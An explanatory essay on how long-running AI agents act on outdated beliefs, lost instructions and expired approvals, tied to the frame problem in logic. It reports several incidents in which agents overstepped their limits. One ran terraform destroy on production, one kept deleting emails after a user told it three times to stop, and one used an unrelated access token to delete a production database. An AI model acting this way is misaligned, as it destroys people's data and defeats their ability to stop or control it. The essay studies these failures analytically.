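# When earlier beliefs stop licensing actions for long-running AI agents

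## How long-running agents rely on what they learned earlier

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. A long-running agent works on one assignment for days or weeks, so much of what it does each day depends on things it found out, wrote down or got permission for earlier. Meanwhile, facts change, sources turn out to be unreliable and managers change their minds. An earlier belief may then no longer justify the action that depends on it, even though nothing inside the agent looks different.

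An agent's belief is anything the agent treats as true when it chooses an action. A belief can be just a line in a text file, and using the word doesn't imply that the agent has inner experience. A belief licenses an action if the belief, together with the agent's instructions and permissions, is enough to justify the action.

Suppose an agent has two weeks to move a company's customer database to new machines. On day 1 it notes that server B is idle and plans to wipe it and put the new database there. A manager approves the wipe on day 2. On day 6 another team starts using server B, and nobody tells the agent. When the agent reaches the wiping step on day 9, it has its note that server B is idle and a record of the manager's approval, both accurate when written. Wiping is a commit, meaning the moment when an action takes lasting effect and nobody can stop it anymore.

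### The loop and its working text

*Graph-based Agent Memory*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a language model with four modules, for perception, reasoning, memory and action, which work in a repeating cycle. The code for such a cycle is fairly short. *Context engineering*, an Anthropic developer guide by Isabella He (2026), gives an example. The program sends the model a text containing the assignment, general instructions and a list of tools. If the model asks to use a tool, such as one that reads files, the program runs it, adds the request and its result to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model answers without asking for a tool or the program reaches a cap on the number of rounds.

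The model keeps no record of the job between rounds. In each round, it has only what it learned in training and the text it is given. When another team starts using server B on day 6, the agent's choices are unaffected until a message or tool result adds that fact to the text.

The text also has a maximum length, the context window, measured in tokens (words and fragments of words). In He's sample assignment, the agent has to compare eight review documents on organisms in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long, for a total of roughly 329,000. A bigger window only postpones the problem. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's notes on the subject, discusses a model with a window of 1,047,576 tokens, and even that can fill up, at which point the agent has to give up or shorten its text. Models also recall details less accurately as the window fills, which engineers call context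 rot.

### Summaries and notes

The usual way to shrink the text is compaction, in which the model summarizes everything so far and continues from the summary. On Anthropic's service this happens by default at 150,000 tokens. According to He, compaction condenses the entire transcript, including user messages, tool results and any earlier summaries, so an agent in its second week may well be working from a summary of a summary. Compaction drops detail deliberately, but it risks dropping a detail that turns out to matter only later. "Server B showed no activity during a ten-minute check on day 1" could easily shrink to "server B is idle", which omits the date and the length of the check.

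A lighter method, tool-result clearing, replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. By default, it starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. Older results can be cleared because the agent can always call the tool again, and a new call on day 9 would return server B's state on day 9. But the agent's own comment that server B is idle remains after the readings it was based on are cleared, and an agent that already has the conclusion may see no reason to check again.

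Neither method carries anything into a new session. For that an agent needs persistent memory, meaning notes that it stores outside its current text and reads back later. In He's setup these are files in a folder, and the model decides when to view, create, edit or delete them. Yang and colleagues reduce memory systems in general to four operations: write, read, update and delete, the last of which removes obsolete or irrelevant entries. Writing is the easy operation, because the agent has the fact in front of it. To delete an obsolete note, the agent must first find out that it has become obsolete, which it can't tell from the note itself.

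*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a design for agent memory, sorts what an agent stores into the user's preferences, raw knowledge from tools, attributes distilled from that knowledge, the agent's own judgements, and artifacts such as finished documents. The judgements depend on the other items. In the paper's example, a user books hotel A for $200 and plans to reconsider if hotel B gets cheaper. Hotel B drops to $160, but cancelling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240. An agent that kept the prices but lost the cancellation terms would switch. The cancellation fee is a premise, meaning a fact that a conclusion, plan or approval depends on. A memory store can easily keep a conclusion after dropping its premises.

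Newer models also get more out of their notes. When Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire, access to persistent files improved its performance three times as much as it improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's. This helps with long jobs, but it also means a bad note can do more harm.

### Approvals

An approval is permission that a person or a policy gives for an action. It has a scope (which actions it covers) and a lifetime, and it rests on its own premises. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, so only seconds pass between permission and action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions choose full automatic approval instead about 20% of the time, and that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often,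 in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They are still paying attention, but they have moved from checking actions beforehand to catching problems as they happen, which works less well for an action like wiping data.

Long jobs also make agents rely more on earlier approvals. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Instead, a person might approve a plan on day 2, or write a standing rule, and the agent acts under it a week later.

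The potential damage depends on how many actions are irreversible. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude made the classifications, often without seeing the customer's wider system.

### How long agents now work unattended

The best-known figures on this subject are the "time horizons" published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an agent completes with 50% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that this measures a task's difficulty and does not directly measure how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. Since May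 2026 the page has carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's task suite. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Human hours are still a useful measure of how much work people hand over. OpenAI estimated that coding agents finished 35% of its research tasks worth four to eight hours of a person's effort without human intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent product Codex, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight human hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the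 year. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, so one agent's work can change the facts on which another relies.

The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Those figures predate the current generation of models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the November 2026 model as able to run loosely defined engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents.

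In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic's technical companion, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote none of the mathematics. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic credits the eventual success to a platform that kept a shared graph of theorem statements outside any single agent's text, from which agents chose what to prove next. Old records are safer to rely on in mathematics than in work such as managing servers, because a theorem that Lean has accepted stays proved, while a server that was idle on day 2 may be in use by day 9.

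Some agent setups run for much longer than any one session. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that started a new Claude Code session five times a day to work on eight of Holloran's software projects. Holloran reviewed and merged the results. An agent can also be "running" while doing almost nothing. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) gave seven agents $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make money. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours straight. An agent's beliefs can become outdated while it sleeps, because when it wakes it resumes from its old text, which doesn't include anything other people did in the meantime.

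### Where the belief about server B sits

By day 9, the belief that server B is idle could be in several places. The original tool result is still in the agent's text unless the agent has compacted it, in which case the belief is a phrase in the summary. The belief may also be in a memory note from day 1 and in an outside file, such as the migration plan that the agent shares with its human colleagues. It is also implicit in the stored permission. The manager approved the wipe because server B was idle, though the record may contain only the word "approved" and a date.

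Changing one of these copies doesn't change the others unless someone has linked them. The team that starts using server B on day 6 might update the company's server inventory without changing any of the copies. If the agent corrects its memory note, the plan will still list server B as free.

### Three ways a belief stops licensing an action

In the story, Server B was idle on day 1 but in use from day 6, so the agent's note went stale, meaning it was true when recorded but later became false. The agent kept relying on it under the persistence assumption, the default that a fact still holds unless something is known to have changed it. An agent could hardly work without this default because it cannot recheck everything before each step.

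Suppose instead that no other team turns up, but the agent took its day 1 reading from a monitoring dashboard, and on day 5 the operations staff announce that the dashboard had stopped collecting data from half the machines. Server B hasn't changed and may well be idle, but the agent has lost its reason for believing so, and wiping the server is no longer justified.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a similar numerical example in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*. An agent manages three linked projects. Quince's implementation may or may not be complete, Rue's audit receipt may or may not be valid, and Verbena, a joint release, can go ahead only if the implementation is complete and the receipt is valid. These two conditions are independent, and each holds with probability 1/2. A wrong decision adds a loss of 1/4 on Quince, 1/4 on Rue and 1/2 on Verbena. If the agent's memory has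 lost the receipt, its expected loss is 1/4 at best, and rereading the archive reduces this to zero.

Then a notice invalidates the receipt. An agent that remembers everything perfectly and sticks to its stored plan again has an expected loss of 1/4. Half the time it wrongly reuses the audit (1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8), and a quarter of the time it also wrongly approves the release (1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8). Rereading the archive cannot help, because the archive still contains the receipt. Discarding everything the agent knew about both projects fixes the audit and the release, but half the time the agent then repeats Quince's finished work, for an expected loss of 1/8. The zero-loss repair is to withdraw what depended on the receipt and keep the rest.

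An agent can lack permission even when all its beliefs about the server are true and well supported. Suppose server B stays idle throughout. The manager might revoke the approval on day 7, or the approval might have been valid for only one week. The approval might also never have covered the action, if the manager agreed to wipe the main disk but the agent's step on day 9 would also erase the attached backups. Checking server B again would have revealed the new team's work, but it wouldn't reveal any of these problems.

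Beliefs that were false from the start are a separate problem. For example, another team might have been using server B all along for a job that runs only on Sunday nights, and the agent checked on a Tuesday. The damage on day 9 is the same, but a more careful check on day 1 would have prevented it, whereas no check on day 1 could have revealed what another team would do on day 6. The broken dashboard doesn't fit clearly into either category, because after the announcement the agent can't tell whether its note was ever true. But it does know that it no longer has grounds for the note, which is reason enough to delay the wipe until it has checked again.

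These failures also happen together. When the other team starts using server B on day 6, the note becomes outdated and the manager's approval no longer has a valid basis. The manager approved the wipe because the agent had reported that the server was idle, so the note and the approval both depend on one check the agent made on day 1. On day 9, however, they look to the agent like two separate reasons to go ahead.

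## Reported failures from outdated beliefs

Server B is an invented example, but several people have described real agents destroying data in similar ways. The best-known accounts date from February to April 2026. They explain what the agent did and when better than they explain why. Almost nobody publishes an agent's full working text, so readers must infer what the agent treated as true from a few quoted lines.

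### DataTalks.Club and the replaced state file

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted all two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries from the DataTalks.Club course platform. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on his newsletter alexeyondata.

The failure involved Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources such as databases and servers. The user writes text files describing the resources they want, and Terraform records the resources it has created in a state file. `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and lists the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists. The same `destroy` command can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on which state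 file is in the folder.

Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, although Claude had advised keeping them separate. He started the deployment at about 10 p.m. on a new computer, forgetting that the state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated the account as empty and began creating everything again. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new resources, asked the agent about it and cancelled, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

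Grigorev told the agent to use AWS's own command-line tool to work out which resources were new, and to delete only those. He also fetched the old Terraform folder, including its state file, and pointed the agent to the archive for comparison. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file overwrote the current one. The old file described the production platform, and Grigorev didn't notice the replacement. The agent then had trouble deleting the duplicates and switched to `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. By about 11 p.m. the production database and its automatic snapshots were gone, along with the production network, load balancers and servers.

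The agent gave a true reason for its plan, that Terraform had created the duplicates. But the plan also depended on an unstated assumption that the state file in the folder listed the duplicates and nothing else. This was true from the cancelled deployment until the agent unpacked the archive, less than an hour later. Unlike the agent in the server B story, which nobody tells about the other team, this agent made its own assumption false. Its text almost certainly recorded the unpacking, but it kept acting on a conclusion that fitted the earlier file.

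Running `terraform state list` would have taken seconds and shown that the state file included the production database. `terraform destroy` also normally lists what it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes", but Grigorev mentions an auto-approve command in his timeline, which skips that confirmation. He had caught the evening's first mistake by reading this kind of list. The second time, he judged the agent's reasoning instead, and because he was relying on the same premise as the agent, his review added very little protection.

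Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a faster AWS support plan, which costs him an extra 10%. About half an hour later, support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and the platform came back. Its table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent to run Terraform, never fully testing a backup restore, and leaving the database too easy to delete. He had also assumed that the state file was already in shared storage and that the backups would survive, but neither was ever true. His account is arguably generous to the agent, which had replaced the state file and was better placed than he was to know it. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, and he now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself. Those changes address the premise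 that failed, while other safeguards, such as deletion protection and separate backups, limit the damage if a different premise fails.

Grigorev's report is about as good as this kind of evidence gets. He gives times, the story embarrasses him, and AWS support confirmed receiving a request to delete everything. But he worked out afterwards how the state file had been replaced, and the few lines he quotes from the session don't show whether the agent overlooked the new file or saw it and misunderstood it.

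### Amazon and the outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times. One was a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon's retail technology teams reviewed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. The newspaper and the company have given different accounts of the causes.

The Financial Times based its account on internal documents. According to Rogelberg (2026) in *'Proceed with caution'*, a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed changes made with generative AI among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, reportedly planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back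 in the loop* that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the newspaper had seen both versions.

Amazon disputes most of this. In a public statement, it says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval requirement. It also says the Financial Times has since corrected some of its initial claims. In the one incident that involved AI tools, Amazon says, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon calls this a user error and says the cause was not AI but its own systems, which let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

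On either account, a person took the action, so this isn't strictly an agent failure, but it is relevant because agents also read outside files such as company wikis. An employee presumably wrote the page when it was accurate, the systems it described changed, and the tool then based its advice on the outdated page. The engineer could have checked when the page was last edited, or tried the change on a small part of the site first. The tool could have included the page's age with its advice.

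The evidence is thin, though. Amazon doesn't identify the page, what it got wrong or when it went out of date. The word "inferred" also leaves open whether the page contained the bad advice or the tool drew a poor conclusion from it. The type of tool is uncertain too, since Roytburg quotes the same sentence with "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool". Amazon also has an interest in downplaying AI's role.

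Amazon also doesn't say which of the outages the wiki advice contributed to, so nobody can estimate the harm it caused. Carbon6, a retail trade blog, relays a Business Insider report on documents that attribute roughly 120,000 lost orders to one early-March problem with delivery estimates. Those documents reportedly linked at least one incident to Q, Amazon's AI assistant. Neither source connects the lost orders to the wiki.

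### Summer Yue's inbox

Three days before Grigorev lost his database, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had to run to a computer to stop an agent from emptying her inbox. She ran the agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces her posts. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in the inbox, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its text into a summary, which by Yue's account left out her instruction to wait.

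Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to discard every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It carried on, so she ended its processes on the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

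If Yue is right about the cause, the agent lost her restriction during compaction, while it was still in force. The agent then acted as if it were free to delete emails. That had never been true, so the agent wasn't relying on a belief that had become outdated. Rechecking the inbox wouldn't have helped, because the agent could have been right about how old and unimportant every email was. It needed to check its permission, either by rereading Yue's original message, if the program had kept a copy, or by asking her before the first deletion. Yue had no easy way to see that the instruction was gone. Her weeks of success on the test inbox showed that the agent obeyed the instruction when it had it, but probably gave very little evidence about longer jobs, since by her account the size of the real inbox triggered compaction.

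Yue's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a lost instruction can't explain why the agent carried on after she sent three new ones. Perhaps the program didn't pass her messages to the model during the run, or the model received them and didn't follow them. When someone asked about other instructions that might have encouraged the agent to act on its own, Yue replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" lines she could find beforehand, might have missed one, and hadn't figured that part out yet. The agent later apologized for violating her instructions and wrote that it had saved a rule to show its plan and get approval first. Such an apology is poor evidence about causes, because the model generates it afterwards from whatever is in the conversation, including the user's complaint.

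The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026 resulted from a belief that had never been checked, rather than one that had become outdated. PocketOS sells software to car rental companies, and its founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. To fix this, it decided to delete a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to the hosting company, Railway. Nine seconds later the production database was gone. The agent afterwards wrote that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Looking up the volume's ID or reading Railway's documentation would have been its first check of this, whereas Grigorev's agent needed to check again.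 Crane had also wrongly believed from the start that the token could only manage web domains. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own version of events, the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway has since recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

### Further cases up to December 2026

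Takase, a two-person Japanese calligraphy business, runs about a dozen specialist agents, which were based on Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 between February and July 2026. The agents start each session by loading shared documents. Takase's *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) reports that the company had corrected a fact in three places but left one old status banner in the documents, and the agents relied on the banner even though the correction was also in their text. The agents also loaded files of accumulated notes at every start. The company found that a confidently worded old note would discourage an agent from running the search that would have corrected it, and it emptied those files.

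The company then had AI models read about 4,000 recorded conversations and extract every failure that somebody or something had caught, roughly 1,900 in total. In about 91% of them, the relevant rule or fact was already in the agent's text. Usually the agent hadn't recognized that it applied, and less often it had but did something else anyway. Only 0.6% of failures in one sample and 2.8% in the other had no relevant rule or fact to load. These counts don't separate outdated beliefs from other mistakes, and the labels are rough, but they fit what happened at DataTalks.Club, where the decisive fact was probably already in the agent's text. They also make it doubtful that giving an agent more information would by itself prevent most such failures.

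In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the reported causes of agent incidents. They gathered 253 incident reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and rebuilt 96 of the incidents on isolated computers, each with a control that lacked only the suspected cause. One was the Replit case of July 2025, in which a coding agent deleted SaaStr's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. In the rebuilt version, the project's automated tests use the live database, and current models wiped it in about half the sessions. In the control, where the tests use a temporary database, the live data survived all 15 sessions.

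Replit's case is therefore like PocketOS. The agent ran into a hazard it hadn't looked for, and the freeze was still in force. This pattern may be the more common one. Of the 72 incidents in the collection that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, and in those the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard such as a shared database. Some of these hazards could have appeared after the agent last checked, which would make them cases like server B, but the reports often lack enough detail to tell.

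In one experiment, Wang and colleagues followed each tool result with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the production database. Harm fell for all five models they tested, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the warning included only the fact and not the consequence, most of the harm remained. By analogy, "the state file has changed" might not have stopped Grigorev's agent, but "`destroy` will now delete the production database" probably would have.

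Headlines are a poor guide to such cases. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covered reports that an agent had erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Wang and colleagues looked into it and found that the broadcaster's own investigation had blamed human error.

### Why these reports can't show how often it happens

The most basic problem with failure reports is that nobody knows how many jobs went well. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 public user reports of problems with coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these down to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures, 326 of them of high or critical severity. The confirmed failures make up about 3% of the reports, but calculating a failure rate would require the total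 number of sessions in which agents did similar work, including those nobody complained about. The severity figures may not be representative either, since people are more likely to report a deleted database than an untidy file.

Publicity further skews which failures get reported. Yue's story spread partly because her job is to keep AI under control, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Companies whose data losses aren't publicly known have good reasons not to write about them. Incident databases mostly share this bias. The AI Incident Database's entry on Yue, *Incident 1542* (2026), is based on a single news report of her own account, and the editors created it almost four months after the event.

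Such entries can also become outdated. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an automatically generated summary, still lists significant data loss, though 6abc reports that both Crane and Railway say the data is back. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. They found two records that the original sources contradicted and could not confirm another seven.

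Some failures surface so late that nobody connects them with the agent's original mistake. In one case collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. It chose an enterprise-grade database without checking how much data there was or what already existed, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. Other outdated beliefs never cause visible harm. If the team that moved onto server B had stored nothing important there, the agent would still have wiped the server because of a false belief, but no one would have posted about it.

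Controlled tests don't supply the missing rate either. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with a built-in hazard, against at most 1% in the controls. This is strong evidence that the hazards matter, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure how often agents meet them in ordinary work.

Takase's own figures have a related problem. It first reported that its written rules had caught none of 19 cases in which agents redid work the company had already settled, while people caught 14 and automatic checks caught five. It later added a correction explaining that the 19 cases came from a search for messages in which a person corrected an agent. That search would miss cases in which a written rule worked, because no one would need to correct the agent. Public incident reports also omit such cases, since an agent that rereads the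 state file and stops in time produces no incident. A simulation, such as one in which an agent runs a shop, can log every time the agent relies on an old belief, including when the belief is still true or the agent checks it first.

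## The frame problem

Agents constantly act on old beliefs, and this usually works because any single event leaves most of the world unchanged. Renaming a file, for example, doesn't change who runs the accounts department. This is obvious to people, but a program that reasons by strict logic can use it only if someone writes it down, which turned out to be surprisingly hard. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. They have largely solved the logical version, but the best-known solution assumes that the program knows about everything that happens, which is rarely true of an agent that shares its servers with other people.

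### Frame axioms

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would choose actions by proving that they lead to its goal. They described the world using situations and fluents. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. A fluent is anything whose value can differ from one situation to the next, such as whether it is raining in Leeds. An action leads from one situation to another. Since nobody can describe the whole universe, the program has only a few facts about each situation.

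In McCarthy and Hayes's example, a caller looks up a friend's number in the phone book and dials it. At the start, the friend is at home and the caller has a telephone. They supplied the rules that looking up a listed number tells you what it is, and that dialling the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. But they couldn't prove that the two people would talk, because both facts were given only for the time before the caller opened the phone book, and the premises didn't rule out that opening a phone book makes telephones disappear. They had to add the premise that looking up a number changes neither fact.

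Logicians now call such a statement a frame axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller case with two actions, painting an object and moving it, and two fluents, its colour and its position. The case needs two frame axioms, one stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and another stating that painting it doesn't change its position.

Two axioms are manageable, but McCarthy and Hayes expected to need as many as mn for n actions and m fluents. In their lecture slides *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) double that number because a fluent can stay true or stay false. An agent with 50 kinds of action and 200 fluents would then need 2 × 50 × 200 = 20,000 axioms, nearly all of them as obvious as the one about phone books.

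Researchers wanted to replace all this with one general rule, that an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The encyclopedia calls this the common sense law of inertia, and it is essentially the persistence assumption. The rule has to allow for exceptions that nobody thought of in advance, such as moving a chair into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never cancels a conclusion.

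### Reiter's axiom

The computer scientist Ray Reiter found a way to stay within classical logic. For each fluent, the programmer lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and then assumes that both lists are complete. If a fluent was false and is now true, an action on the first list must have happened. If it was true and is now false, an action on the second list must have happened. Provided that no action does both at once, Brachman and Levesque show, all of this amounts to a single successor state axiom for each fluent F:

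F(do(a, s)) ⟺ a makes F true in s, or (F(s) and a does not make F false in s)

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For example, a fragile vase is broken after an action if the action was dropping it or setting off a bomb beside it, or if the vase was already broken and the action wasn't repairing it. The agent with 50 actions and 200 fluents now needs 200 of these axioms, plus 50 precondition axioms, one for each action, and some statements that actions with different names are different. Each of the 200 axioms is short if few actions affect its fluent.

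For server B, the axiom would be roughly:

Idle(B, do(a, s)) ⟺ a ends the last job on B, or (Idle(B, s) and a does not start a job on B)

Suppose that between day 1 and day 9 the agent copies some tables, runs test queries and emails its manager. None of these actions starts a job on server B, so applying the axiom once per action proves that server B is idle on day 9. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is false because another team has been using the server since day 6.

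The axiom covers jobs that anyone starts, but the sequence of actions that the agent reasons over doesn't include the event itself, so a longer list of causes wouldn't help. Brachman and Levesque list this among the limitations of the formalism, which can't represent hidden actions by outsiders. McCarthy and Hayes anticipated this in 1969, when they wrote that many processes go on at once and that a description with only one activity at a time wouldn't be adequate. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, suspected that the ultimate limit was the lack of any uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents.

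In *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, De Giacomo and Levesque proposed a repair in which each axiom has a guard, a condition under which it applies. One of their examples is a robot in a building with doors. If the robot is alone, only its own actions open and close the doors, so it can work out from memory whether a door is open. If other people are around, the axiom doesn't apply, and the robot can conclude nothing about a door until it stands in front of the door and reads its sensor. A robot that closes a door and later finds it open can infer that it isn't alone. They proved that their method gives only answers that follow from the axioms and the sensor readings, but sometimes it gives no answer because the robot hasn't looked in the right places.

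This fits server B well, except that the guard, something like "nobody else can use server B", is also a fluent. It might be true on day 1 and false on day 6 without the agent finding out. The agent could make it true by reserving the server, if the company has a reservation system that other teams can't ignore. Otherwise the agent has to treat the guard as false and check the server again before wiping anything.

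### The Yale shooting problem

Reiter's axioms require someone to list the causes of every change. A less demanding approach is to assume that as little changes as possible. In the 1980s, McCarthy proposed a version of this that labels every failure of inertia an abnormality. Among the histories that fit the axioms, it keeps only those with a minimal set of abnormalities, meaning that no other history's abnormalities are a proper subset of theirs.

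Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this fails on a very short story, which became the Yale shooting problem, after their university. Fred is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots Fred. In the axioms, shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, and waiting does nothing. Any reader concludes that Fred dies, but two histories turn out to be minimal:

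| History | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Fred dead | Fred stops being alive during the shooting |
| Unintended | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun unloaded, Fred alive | Fred alive | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Fred's death is an abnormality if the gun stays loaded, and the unloading is an abnormality if it doesn't. No history has fewer abnormalities than these two, and neither one's abnormalities include the other's. Both histories therefore pass the test, and the theory proves only that Fred ends up either alive or dead.

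One repair is to prefer histories in which abnormalities come as late as possible. Fred's death comes later than the mysterious unloading, so this rule selects the intended history. Hanks and McDermott saw that the rule has limits, since it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded if several years passed before the shot. The rule also goes wrong for changes that nobody saw. If an agent finds server B idle on day 1 and busy on day 9, the rule dates the change to just before the second check. The agent would then keep trusting whatever it had concluded about the server on day 8.

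Reiter's axiom gets Fred's case right without choosing between histories. Under the axiom, the gun stays loaded unless somebody fires or unloads it, and waiting does neither. The answer depends on knowing how guns come to be unloaded, which can't be learned by counting changes. The encyclopedia describes the logical problem as more or less solved. According to Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, even a simple default rule that Reiter proposed in 1980 turned out to work. The Yale example had cast doubt on that rule, although Hanks and McDermott had tested a different one.

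### Indirect effects and endless preconditions

Even for an agent that works alone, the lists are hard to write, partly because actions have indirect effects. Researchers call this the ramification problem. When Grigorev's agent unpacked the archive that replaced its state file, the only direct effect was new files in a folder. A list of the effects of unpacking an archive would include those files but probably not the danger to the production database, which also depends on how Terraform works. A program that doesn't infer that danger will carry its old belief about `destroy` forward by inertia, even though its own action made the belief false.

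The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything an action needs in order to work. McCarthy and Hayes noticed it in their phone call example. The call could fail, for example, because someone has torn the page out of the phone book, the caller is blind, or the phone company printed the wrong number. Similarly, an agent publishing a software release overnight might check the tests and the version number, but the release could still fail because a signing certificate expired at midnight. McCarthy and Hayes suggested concluding that an action will probably work unless a known fact implies otherwise, though they warned that the idea was very tentative.

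This is a good policy for the software release, since a failed attempt usually produces an error message and the agent can then fix the cause. It works poorly for wiping a disk because the command succeeds whether or not another team's data is there, so the agent gets no error message when a precondition isn't met.

### Which beliefs to reconsider

Philosophers borrowed the name for the broader question of how a mind can tell which of its beliefs to reconsider when something changes, without going through all of them. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, introduced it with a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 knows that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come along. In the rest of the story, as summarised in Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a second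 robot is still working out everything that follows from pulling out the wagon when the bomb goes off. A third is supposed to ignore irrelevant implications, but is still identifying them when the bomb goes off.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can limit the search in advance, because anything a mind knows could be relevant. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot must update the cup's location and can ignore the room temperature, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that knows as much as a person would take far too long to check every belief after every movement. If it stops earlier, it can't be sure it has found every belief that needs updating. Fodor called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem".

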